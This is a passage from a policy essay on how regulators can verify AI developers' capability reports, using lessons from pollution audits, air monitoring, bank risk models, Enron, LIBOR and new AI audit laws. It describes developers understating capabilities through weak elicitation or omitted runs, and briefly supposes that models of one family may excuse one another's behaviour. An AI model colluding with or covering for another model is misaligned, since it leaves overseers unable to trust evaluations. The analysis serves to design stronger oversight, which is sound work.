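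The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the way the regulator penalised violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was under half the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where plants expected a severe penalty.

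The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors under the new rules began to be paid for accuracy, but they all began receiving that pay at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings if no one rechecked them, and could still attract business by being lenient if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

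The regulator approved the changes in 2012 but did not put them into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funded the study. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

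An AI evaluator that relies on a developer for fees and model access has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. Random rechecks would also work for AI, especially if the regulator sampled individual test results. If each result has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, a developer that falsifies ten has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them rechecked.

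But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of plants, whereas AI has a few large developers and few evaluators able to test their models. Random assignment therefore gives less protection, because an evaluator can expect to meet the same developer again soon. The colleges also rechecked the auditors' work by measuring the same pollutants in the same way. Rechecks of this kind catch invented results but not weak elicitation. If a developer gave its model poor tools and only one attempt per task, a second evaluator who followed the same procedure would get the same low score.

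### Air monitors on a published calendar

A low reading can mislead even when the instrument is accurate and nobody alters the result. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep particulate matter below national limits, but many monitoring sites measure it only one day in six. The EPA allows this in order to save money. According to 1993 EPA figures cited in *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021), a site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it ran daily. The EPA publishes each year's monitoring dates in advance.

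Zou used satellite data to check air quality on the other five days at 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013. On average, the satellite detected 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. He found no such gap at sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared after a site on the six-day schedule closed. Both results support his explanation that people temporarily reduced pollution in response to the monitoring schedule.

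The gap between monitored and unmonitored days was larger than average where a county had more at stake. It exceeded 7 percent when the county's particle level in the previous month was above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was no gap when recent air had been clean. If a county's true average were 15.5 and pollution were 7 percent lower on monitored days than on the rest, its monitors would show about 14.6 and the county would pass. This example assumes that the gap lasts all year and that ground monitors would record the same percentage gap as the satellite, which measures a whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning.

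Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. Many issue public warnings when they forecast bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10 percent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so polluters must have contributed too. Counties with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and so can adjust their output, were more likely to have large gaps.

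Some local governments may also have avoided measuring pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local governments had issued warnings based on their own forecasts. Across more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with signs of strategic shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

Measuring more often appears to shrink the gap. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap averaged less than 0.3 percent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The United States is also switching to continuous monitors, but at the pace Zou observed, the network for fine particles won't be fully continuous until 2035.

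The state AI laws give developers a similar opportunity, because they know when a report is due and choose when to test. A developer could test an early version, continue training and report that result at release. It could also test thoroughly before release but not retest after adding tools that make the model more capable. Developers often forecast a model's performance before training. Regulators with access to those forecasts could adapt Mu and colleagues' method to check whether developers tend to skip tests on which they expected a high score.

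An AI model is easier to check than air in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and let someone test it months later, while nobody can go back and measure past air at ground level. This helps only if the law requires developers to keep the copies, along with the tools and settings they used.

### Coal samples and automatic monitors in China

China opened a national carbon market for power plants in July 2021. Plants needed permits for their emissions, and they calculated those emissions partly from the carbon content of their coal. A plant that didn't test its coal had to use a high default value of 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule of heat. If a test showed 0.027 instead, the plant's calculated emissions fell by about 20 percent.

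The default encouraged plants to test, but it also made a false test result valuable. In March 2022, after inspections in late 2021, China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment publicly named four consulting, testing and verification firms for false or careless work, including forged test reports and fake coal samples. The ministry published these cases as examples, so they don't show how common falsification was. It also lowered the default to 0.03085 that year, which reduced the benefit of a 0.027 result to about 12 percent.

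A regulator could use a similar default for AI by presuming that an untested model has a dangerous capability. Developers could then no longer protect themselves by staying silent, as firms can in Dye's model. The EU already does something similar for models above its compute threshold. But the stricter the presumption, the more a developer gains from a misleadingly low score. A second laboratory can check a coal result by testing part of the same sample, and the carbon content doesn't depend on how hard the laboratory tries. A model's score does depend on how hard the tester tries to elicit the capability, so the regulator would also have to specify how much elicitation is enough to overturn the presumption.

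China had more success when it took control of air-quality readings away from local officials. The central government judged those officials partly on pollution, and they had influence over the monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution that cities reported just before and just after their monitors became automatic. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particulate matter, rose immediately by about 35 percent and stayed higher. Because cities switched on different dates, a real rise in pollution is unlikely to explain the jump. The earlier figures were therefore about 26 percent too low (1 − 1/1.35), although part of that gap may be due to poor manual measurement rather than deliberate falsification.

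Automation didn't remove the incentive to influence the readings. Private firms operate the monitoring stations, and *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines cities that award other contracts to the firm running their monitors. It finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs such a contract. Which firm monitored a city was unrelated to the city's characteristics, so a city could gain influence over a firm it hadn't chosen by offering it other business afterwards.

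Automatic records could make some AI reports more reliable by making it harder for developers to omit bad runs. A computing cluster can log how many operations a training run used, and evaluation software can log every test, including the number of attempts and the tools available. But no sensor measures capability the way an air monitor measures particles, so someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well. If the evaluator making those choices also sells the developer consulting or other services, it has a reason to please the developer, even if a regulator assigned it and pays for the test.

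## Lessons from false financial reports

A bank's risk is an estimate of losses that haven't happened yet, so it is harder to check than particles in the air, which anyone with an instrument can measure. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks make that estimate with models they design themselves, so these banks are in much the same position as a developer that runs its own capability evaluations.

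### How a low estimate saves a bank money

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses if its investments fail. Riskier assets require more capital. Capital is expensive, especially for a bank that is short of it, so a bank saves money when its estimate of risk is low.

For securities that a bank trades, the estimate is called value-at-risk. A one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at the 99 percent level means that the bank expects to lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in 100. Under the rules that applied from the 1990s until after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank scaled this figure up to ten days by multiplying it by √10, then multiplied the result by at least 3. It therefore needed

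$50 million × √10 × 3 ≈ $474 million

in capital. If it had reported $40 million instead, it would have needed $95 million less.

Regulators checked the estimates by counting exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its reported value-at-risk. The multiplier stayed at 3 if a bank had four or fewer exceptions in a year, then rose in steps to 4 at ten exceptions. At ten, the regulator could also suspend the bank's own model and make it use a harsher standard model.

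The higher multiplier was a weak penalty because it applied to the figure that the bank had understated. A bank that reported 25 percent too little and then faced the maximum multiplier needed capital of 0.75 × 4 = 3 times its true value-at-risk, the same as an honest bank, and until then it had needed less. It might also escape the penalty altogether. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates by 20 percent for one quarter and reports honestly for the other three has about a 66 percent chance of staying at four exceptions or fewer, compared with 89 percent for an honest bank.

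### When banks understated their trading risk

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines reported value-at-risk and exceptions for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks' overall average of 0.54 was close to that rate, but they had only 0.09 exceptions a quarter before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

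Market turmoil alone could have caused that swing, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. A bank that started a quarter with capital one standard deviation lower had 1.17 more exceptions in that quarter. By their rough calculation, such a bank understated its value-at-risk by about 20 percent. The effect was strongest just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, when capital was scarce and regulators most needed accurate figures.

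A bank short of capital might simply have a bad model. To test this, the researchers compared banks on either side of the limit of four exceptions. A bank about to cross the limit has a reason to be cautious, while one that has crossed it already faces extra scrutiny and has less reason to avoid another exception. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change suddenly at that point. Yet banks just above the limit had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. The group above the limit has only 24 observations, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

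An AI regulator could be misled if it judges developers by the average accuracy of their reports. A developer may report accurately for years, when little depends on the result, and understate capabilities only for the model whose launch a high rating would delay.

### The same borrower with two estimates

For ordinary loans, the main estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. In 2007, Germany introduced a system based on banks' own estimates. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that banks systematically underreported this risk, especially where they gained most from doing so.

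Germany's introduction of the system allowed an unusually clean comparison because supervisors approved each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore reported estimated default probabilities that determined its capital requirement for some loans and had no effect on it for others. Behn and colleagues compared these two groups of loans at the 45 German banks that adopted the system, using central bank records from 2008 to 2012.

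| Average for the 45 banks | Estimate affects capital | Estimate doesn't affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Risk weight under the new formula | 49% | 59% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when a bank calculates its required capital, and the bank needed capital equal to 8 percent of that share. A €100 million loan therefore required about €3.9 million in capital at the lower weight and €4.7 million at the higher one.

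The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of companies. Behn and colleagues therefore compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where only one bank's estimate affected the capital it had to hold. That bank's estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower, although both banks were predicting whether the same company would default. Using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

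In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) similarly found that when several banks had lent jointly to one borrower, the banks with less capital reported lower risk.

None of this proves that anyone lied. Behn and colleagues write that their paper is not about outright fraud. Banks didn't cut their risk estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new system, and supervisors would have noticed if they had. The gap came mainly from new loans, perhaps because loan officers left out unfavourable impressions that no rule required them to record. A bank may also have won business mostly from borrowers whose risk its model happened to underestimate. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they rated as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk.

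The interest rates suggest that an AI developer's real opinion of its model shows in how it uses the model. If a developer tells a regulator that a model can't work unsupervised for a day, but gives it day-long tasks in its own research, that use is better evidence of what the developer believes.

### Floors and standard formulas

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, still lets banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, but limits how much the models can lower that amount. In 2017 it agreed on an output floor, which requires a bank to hold at least 72.5 percent of the capital given by the standard formulas. If the standard formulas require €100 million and a bank's models give €60 million, the bank needs €72.5 million. Lowering the estimate from €60 million to €50 million would not reduce the requirement, but lowering it from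 €100 million to €75 million would. Banks must also publish results from the standard formulas alongside their own, and supervisors have asked banks to run their models on identical hypothetical portfolios to see which banks' estimates are unusually low.

A floor for AI could treat every model above a certain amount of training compute as at least moderately dangerous, whatever its test scores. But the banking formulas are based on decades of data on loan losses, and nobody has a comparable record linking compute to harm. The common portfolio is easier to copy. A regulator could have several developers evaluate the same openly available model and compare their scores. A developer might still test the shared model more thoroughly than its own.

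Behn and colleagues doubt that the problem would disappear if supervisors supplied the models, because banks would change their behaviour to suit whatever model was in force.

### Enron and the auditor it paid

Listed companies have long needed an outside auditor to check their accounts, but they also pay that auditor. Enron, an American energy-trading company, used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and Andersen risked losing both fees if it objected to the accounts.

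That $52 million was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from an angry client. The partners in Houston, where Enron had its headquarters, depended on the account much more. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) cites research that found more manipulation of profits among clients of Andersen's Houston office than among clients of its rivals' offices there. Across the country, though, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that Andersen's clients committed more fraud than other companies, whose auditors were also paid by their clients.

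Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect audit firms, which had largely regulated themselves. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers. Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts, and face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify a false report. But companies still pay their own auditors, whereas auditors in the Gujarat experiment were paid from a central fund.

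The evidence on whether the act reduced misreporting is mixed. In the data that Dyck and colleagues use, the share of large companies committing securities fraud that later came to light fell from 4.8 percent in 2000–2001 to 2.3 percent in 2004–2005. But fraud also tends to rise in booms and fall afterwards, so the act may not have caused the drop. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act, but did more to raise reported profits through business decisions, such as cutting research spending.

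The act also costs companies money, an estimated $19.9 billion a year in the early period. Dyck and colleagues calculate that it would pay for itself if it reduced the share of large companies committing fraud by one percentage point.

### Estimating the fraud that nobody found

Calculating that share requires the number of undiscovered frauds, which Andersen's collapse made it possible to estimate. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices were also scrutinizing these companies. Other companies came under more suspicion after Enron too, but less than Andersen's former clients did.

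Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their method assumes that both groups had committed fraud equally often, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. The normal detection rate is then

share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught.

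For example, if 2 percent of other companies and 6 percent of the former clients were caught, the normal detection rate would be one third. They calculated this rate for four kinds of misconduct.

| Kind of misconduct | Large companies involved in known cases, per year | Estimated share detected | Total if one third are detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors brought to light | about 1% | 29% | about 3% |
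| Accounts later corrected for more than clerical errors | 13.5% | 34% | 41% |
| All securities fraud | 3.4% | 47% | 10% |
| Cases leading to SEC accounting enforcement | 2.6% | 52% | about 8% |

Their best estimate is one third (95 percent confidence interval: 24 to 45 percent), based on the first two rows, where auditors were most likely to find the misconduct. It implies that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year (7 to 14 percent). "Fraud" here means allegations that mostly ended in settlements, and the sample includes only 21 frauds that auditors brought to light. When they repeated the comparison for cases exposed in 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly, which supports the view that scrutiny caused the original gap.

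The true total is probably higher. If the new auditors and everyone else found only 80 percent of the fraud among Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be about 27 percent instead of 33 percent, and nearly 13 percent of large companies would be committing fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that employees, the media and industry regulators uncover more fraud than auditors do.

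These rates can't be applied directly to AI developers, but they show that the absence of proven cases is weak evidence that reports are accurate. Suppose there are five large developers, each with a 10 percent chance of filing a seriously false report in any year, and that one in three such reports comes to light. Over two years, the expected number of false reports is one, but there is still about a 71 percent chance that the public hears of none.

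### LIBOR, a figure pushed both ways

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, helped set the interest on loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they could borrow from other banks. In 2008 the dollar panel had 16 members. The organisers dropped the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the other eight.

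Barclays, a British bank, admitted in 2012 that it had manipulated the borrowing rates it submitted for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and paid about $450 million to British and American authorities. During the financial crisis, managers told staff to submit lower rates because a high one suggested that other banks didn't trust Barclays. Its traders also asked colleagues to move the submission up on some days and down on others, because they held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR.

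A bank could profit from a small change in the figure it reported. If it lowered its figure by 0.04 percentage points and stayed among the middle eight, the average of those eight fell by 0.005 points. On contracts covering $100 billion for three months, that drop was worth $1.25 million.

Barclays understated its borrowing costs in some Libor submissions to look financially sound, but it also raised or lowered submissions to benefit its traders. A regulator who knew only about the first motive would have corrected the figures upwards, making them less accurate on days when Barclays had already inflated them. Similarly, an AI developer may want to understate its capabilities to regulators and overstate them to investors, so an outsider who knows about only one of these motives can't tell which way a given report is wrong.

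LIBOR also shows how hard it is to prove that an estimate is false. In 2022, an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders. The bank had to submit a rate at which it *could* borrow, and prosecutors had not shown that it couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted. A developer that picks the most convenient figure from a defensible range may be equally hard to convict, even if staff messages reveal the motive.

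Reformers first delayed publication of each bank's submission by three months, which reduced the pressure on banks to look financially sound. Regulators then replaced the dollar rate with one calculated from actual overnight loans, and the last panel of banks submitting dollar rates closed in 2023.

### Figures with a second party

Most entries in a company's accounts involve a second party that keeps its own record, as a lender does for a loan. If a company claims a sale of $10 million, an auditor can ask the customer whether it bought the goods and the bank whether the money arrived. To fake the sale convincingly, the company must invent a customer or find one willing to lie. The second party has to be independent, since Enron evaded this check by dealing with partnerships that its own finance chief ran.

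A capability evaluation often involves no one but the developer, which tests its own model with its own questions on its own computers and keeps the only log. If staff delete a run in which the model did well, no customer or bank has a copy. The false claims in the AI-washing cases were easier to disprove partly because other people had done the work that the companies credited to machines.

Banks' risk estimates also have no second party to confirm them, but supervisors can compare them with actual defaults. The 45 German banks had more than 51,000 loans under the new system in 2008. A default rate of 1.8 percent would mean about 920 defaults, and a rate of 2.5 percent about 1,280, a difference that a supervisor can see within a year. Suppose a developer reported a 1.8 percent chance that each of its models would contribute to a serious incident, when the true chance was 2.5 percent. After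 20 models, the expected number of incidents would be 0.5 instead of 0.36, and nobody could detect that difference from the number of incidents that occurred.

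## Who audits the reports and how

Most capability evaluations lack a second party to check the results, and an independent auditor can fill that role. The auditor knows less about the model than the developer does and doesn't have the resources to check everything, so someone has to decide which reports to check and how often. Economists have studied this problem for loans, taxes and insurance since the 1970s.

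### Which reports to check

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered an investor who funds a business whose earnings only the owner can see. The investor can inspect the books, but at a cost. The owner gains by understating earnings, so the best simple arrangement is a fixed repayment, with an inspection only when the owner claims to be unable to pay it. Townsend also showed that random inspections can do better, because the threat of inspection only has to make lying unprofitable on average.

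*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies an authority that collects money from people whose wealth it can't see and announces its audit policy in advance. In the best schemes, the chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, and people who are audited and found honest get money back. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) allows for people who dislike risk and still finds that audits should be random and reward honesty.

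A regulator worried about understatement should check reports of low capability, because reporting high capability brings costly duties. In the invented example used earlier, a developer saves $60 million in duties by falsely reporting that its model is below a threshold. Suppose an audit always exposes the lie, which then costs the developer $300 million. If the regulator audits every high report and no low ones, lying lets the developer avoid the audit as well as the duties, so understatement is more attractive than it would be with no audits at all. If the regulator instead audits 20 percent of low reports, lying costs an average of 0.2 × $300 million = $60 million, which equals the savings, and any higher rate makes honesty cheaper. High reports may still need an audit of the developer's safeguards, but that audit won't deter understatement.

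Rewarding honesty reduces the number of audits needed. Suppose every developer that reports low capability pays a $15 million deposit, and the regulator audits 15 percent of them and pays $100 million to each one it finds honest. Honest developers break even on average, since 0.15 × 100 = 15. A developer that lies always loses the deposit and has a 15 percent chance of losing another $300 million, so lying still costs $60 million on average, with a quarter fewer audits. A start-up might struggle to find the deposit, and few legislatures would vote for the payment, but a regulator could offer something similar by letting developers that pass an audit release their next model sooner.

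These schemes work only if the regulator keeps auditing. When they succeed, auditors find almost no false reports, so a government looking for savings will be tempted to cut the audits, which would restore the incentive to misreport.

In Border and Sobel's model, the tax agency audits the lowest reports most because a taxpayer saves more with each further understatement. AI duties begin at a threshold, so a developer gains nothing more by reporting a score far below it. Suppose the threshold is a score of 60 and the AI model really scores 65. Reporting 59 saves the same $60 million as reporting 30, but the smaller lie is easier to explain as a difference in method. If an audit can prove the 6-point lie one time in four and the 35-point lie four times in five, then to deter both lies the regulator has to audit 80 percent of reports of 59 but only 25 percent of reports of 30. Reports just below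 the threshold therefore need the most audits. A regulator worried about exaggeration to investors would audit the highest claims instead.

### What an auditor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of private auditors with deep access to developers' confidential information. The auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and the others come from more than 20 organisations, including several that already test models for developers.

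How a developer finds its auditor matters as much as the auditor's skill. Suppose each of three firms independently has a 30 percent chance of accepting a weak report. A developer that can approach all three has a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7^3) of finding one that will. Brundage and colleagues would limit this shopping with standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One model is Gujarat's, which paid auditors from a central fund and assigned them at random. Illinois already has part of such a system. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state's emergency agency may charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law. A similar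 levy could pay auditors whom the state assigns.

Auditors can depend on a developer for their tools as well as their fees. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. If models in that family tend to overlook or excuse one another's behaviour, the analysis could be biased in the same way.

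An auditor testing for dangerous capabilities needs the model's weights or a version without safety training, because the public version will refuse many of the requests. The auditor can use test logs to check whether the developer left any tests out of its report, and access to internal models lets the auditor examine systems that never go on sale. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to all of these, along with staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power.

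Developers object that secrets could leak, and stolen weights could do more damage than a false report. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. These precautions also make it easier for a developer to control what the auditor finds. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so in two days they would have had only the incomplete set.

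The auditor also needs some tests that the developer has never seen. But on the developer's own servers, staff can read the questions as they arrive, so each test is secret only until its first use. To avoid this, the auditor could run a copy of the model on an isolated machine that it controls. A digital fingerprint of the weights, recorded beforehand, would let the auditor confirm that it tested the same model that went on sale. The auditor could also pick the test date or, after the release, choose a saved version at random to test.

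Even when the test questions are secret, a model's score depends on elicitation, so the auditor should use its own tools and methods as well as the developer's. Suppose the developer reports a success rate of 20 percent and the auditor gets 45 percent. If the auditor needed only two days and widely available software, the developer could easily have found the higher figure, and its report was an understatement. The report was probably honest when written if the auditor needed six months and a new technique.

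A second auditor can check the first, but Gujarat's method of paying auditors for agreeing with the checker needs to change, because an auditor who draws more capability out of a model than the checker does would lose money for doing better work. It would make more sense to pay for successes that the checker can reproduce from the first auditor's records. This would reward effort and keep auditors from inventing successes, since the checker would rerun them.

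Finally, the auditor has to be free to announce each audit before it starts and to publish its report afterward. Otherwise outsiders can't tell a failed audit from one that never took place.

### Four levels of assurance

Few audits would meet all these conditions, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much an outsider can rely on the result. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on how much the auditor sees and how much it must take on trust. The last column of the table shows what the descriptions of the levels imply.

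| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Whether the company left out other results or other models |
| AAL-2 | Near-term goal for the leading developers | Whether claims fit non-public records and practices across the company | Whether the records themselves are complete |
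| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The company's systems, processes and risks, with less taken on trust | Whether a determined company has deceived the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Whether an honest company has missed something |

Take the developer whose model solved 5 of 40 biological weapons tasks without tools and 22 with them, and whose system card gives only the first result. An AAL-1 auditor could confirm that result. It might also find the higher score by testing the model with its own tools, but it would be unlikely to learn that the developer already knew about it. An AAL-2 auditor could find the second run in the logs or hear about it from staff. If the developer had deleted the run and told staff not to mention it, only an AAL-4 audit would be sure to expose it.

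Since AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet possible, no audit available today can rule out a well-hidden lie. Some people will read a clean report as if it did. Suppose 10 percent of developers' reports are seriously false, and an audit exposes 30 percent of the false ones without ever accusing an honest developer. After a clean audit, the chance that a report is false falls only from 10 percent to

0.07/(0.07 + 0.90) ≈ 7.2 percent.

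If the audit caught 90 percent of false reports, the chance would fall to about 1.1 percent. Publishing the assurance level with each result would help readers tell these cases apart.

Test results may also be misleading. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings that evaluators test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

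Audit results also go out of date when a developer changes a model or the software around it, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They recommend automated monitoring between full audits, plus a new review after a major release or a serious incident. To keep audits from becoming a routine exercise, they propose an "auditor of auditors", like the board that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

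### Audits in law

Three legal regimes now provide for outside checks, and the leading developers have also made voluntary promises. The table's Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill. Its California entries come from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the access and funding of Anthropic's evaluators.

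| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | Publication | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Compulsory every year from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Left to the parties | No duty to publish a developer's results | Voluntary for developers |
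| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | No duty to publish the results | Powers enforceable since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic, for the first one | Comparable to an employee's | Under negotiation in October 2026 | First evaluator named |
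| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI chooses; funding unclear | Not settled | Under negotiation in October 2026 | Contracts not final in October 2026 |

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law but doesn't have to test a model. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the signed act as limiting the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks. In the engrossed bill, that section also contains the duty to publish a report with each new model and the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could compare a system card with the test logs behind it. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor may have no reason to look for incidents the developer didn't report. Levi and colleagues, however, read the audit as covering the act's obligations in general.

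The bill bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the auditor still wants to be hired again the next year. The developer can also forbid note-taking and copying, and even the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

It is not clear who will do these audits. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* notes that Illinois has created no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors.

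California has done the reverse, regulating auditors without requiring companies to hire one. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risk, and it can suspend one for misrepresentation or conflicts of interest. AB 1405 applies more widely, to anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law. These auditors must register with the state from January 2029. They can't review their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The public will also be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the registry, according to CalMatters.

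A developer still has one reason to volunteer. If someone sues it over harm from a model, a court can consider an audit, though the audit doesn't settle the case. This rewards developers more for having an audit than for having a demanding one, so the rigor of audits depends largely on which auditors the state approves. Governor Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 directing officials to publish the criteria by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The software trade group BSA called the framework premature even after amendments removed a planned state commission and minimum safety standards. Evaluation science is weak, which supports that objection, but Illinois developers will need auditors in 2028 even if it hasn't matured, and a vetted list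 would help them.

The EU's arrangement comes closest to what the theory recommends, because the regulator decides whom to check. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from any provider of a general-purpose model, including one that claims its model is just below the compute threshold. If the answers are insufficient to judge whether the provider has complied, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. It can also evaluate models with systemic risk to investigate that risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

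These powers concern models on the EU market, so they probably don't reach most models that a developer keeps in-house. The Commission also needs specialists who could earn far more at the companies they would be testing. No Article 92 evaluation appears to have become public by December 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, but excuses those that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

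### Evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which commits them to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. The one-page accord does not specify how the reviews should work.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to go further by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to watch training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and deploys its models. Embedded evaluators could notice conduct that tests miss, such as a decision not to run an evaluation, because they may be present when staff discuss it.

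Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Enron's auditor also had other significant business with the company it audited. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would avoid this conflict of interest.

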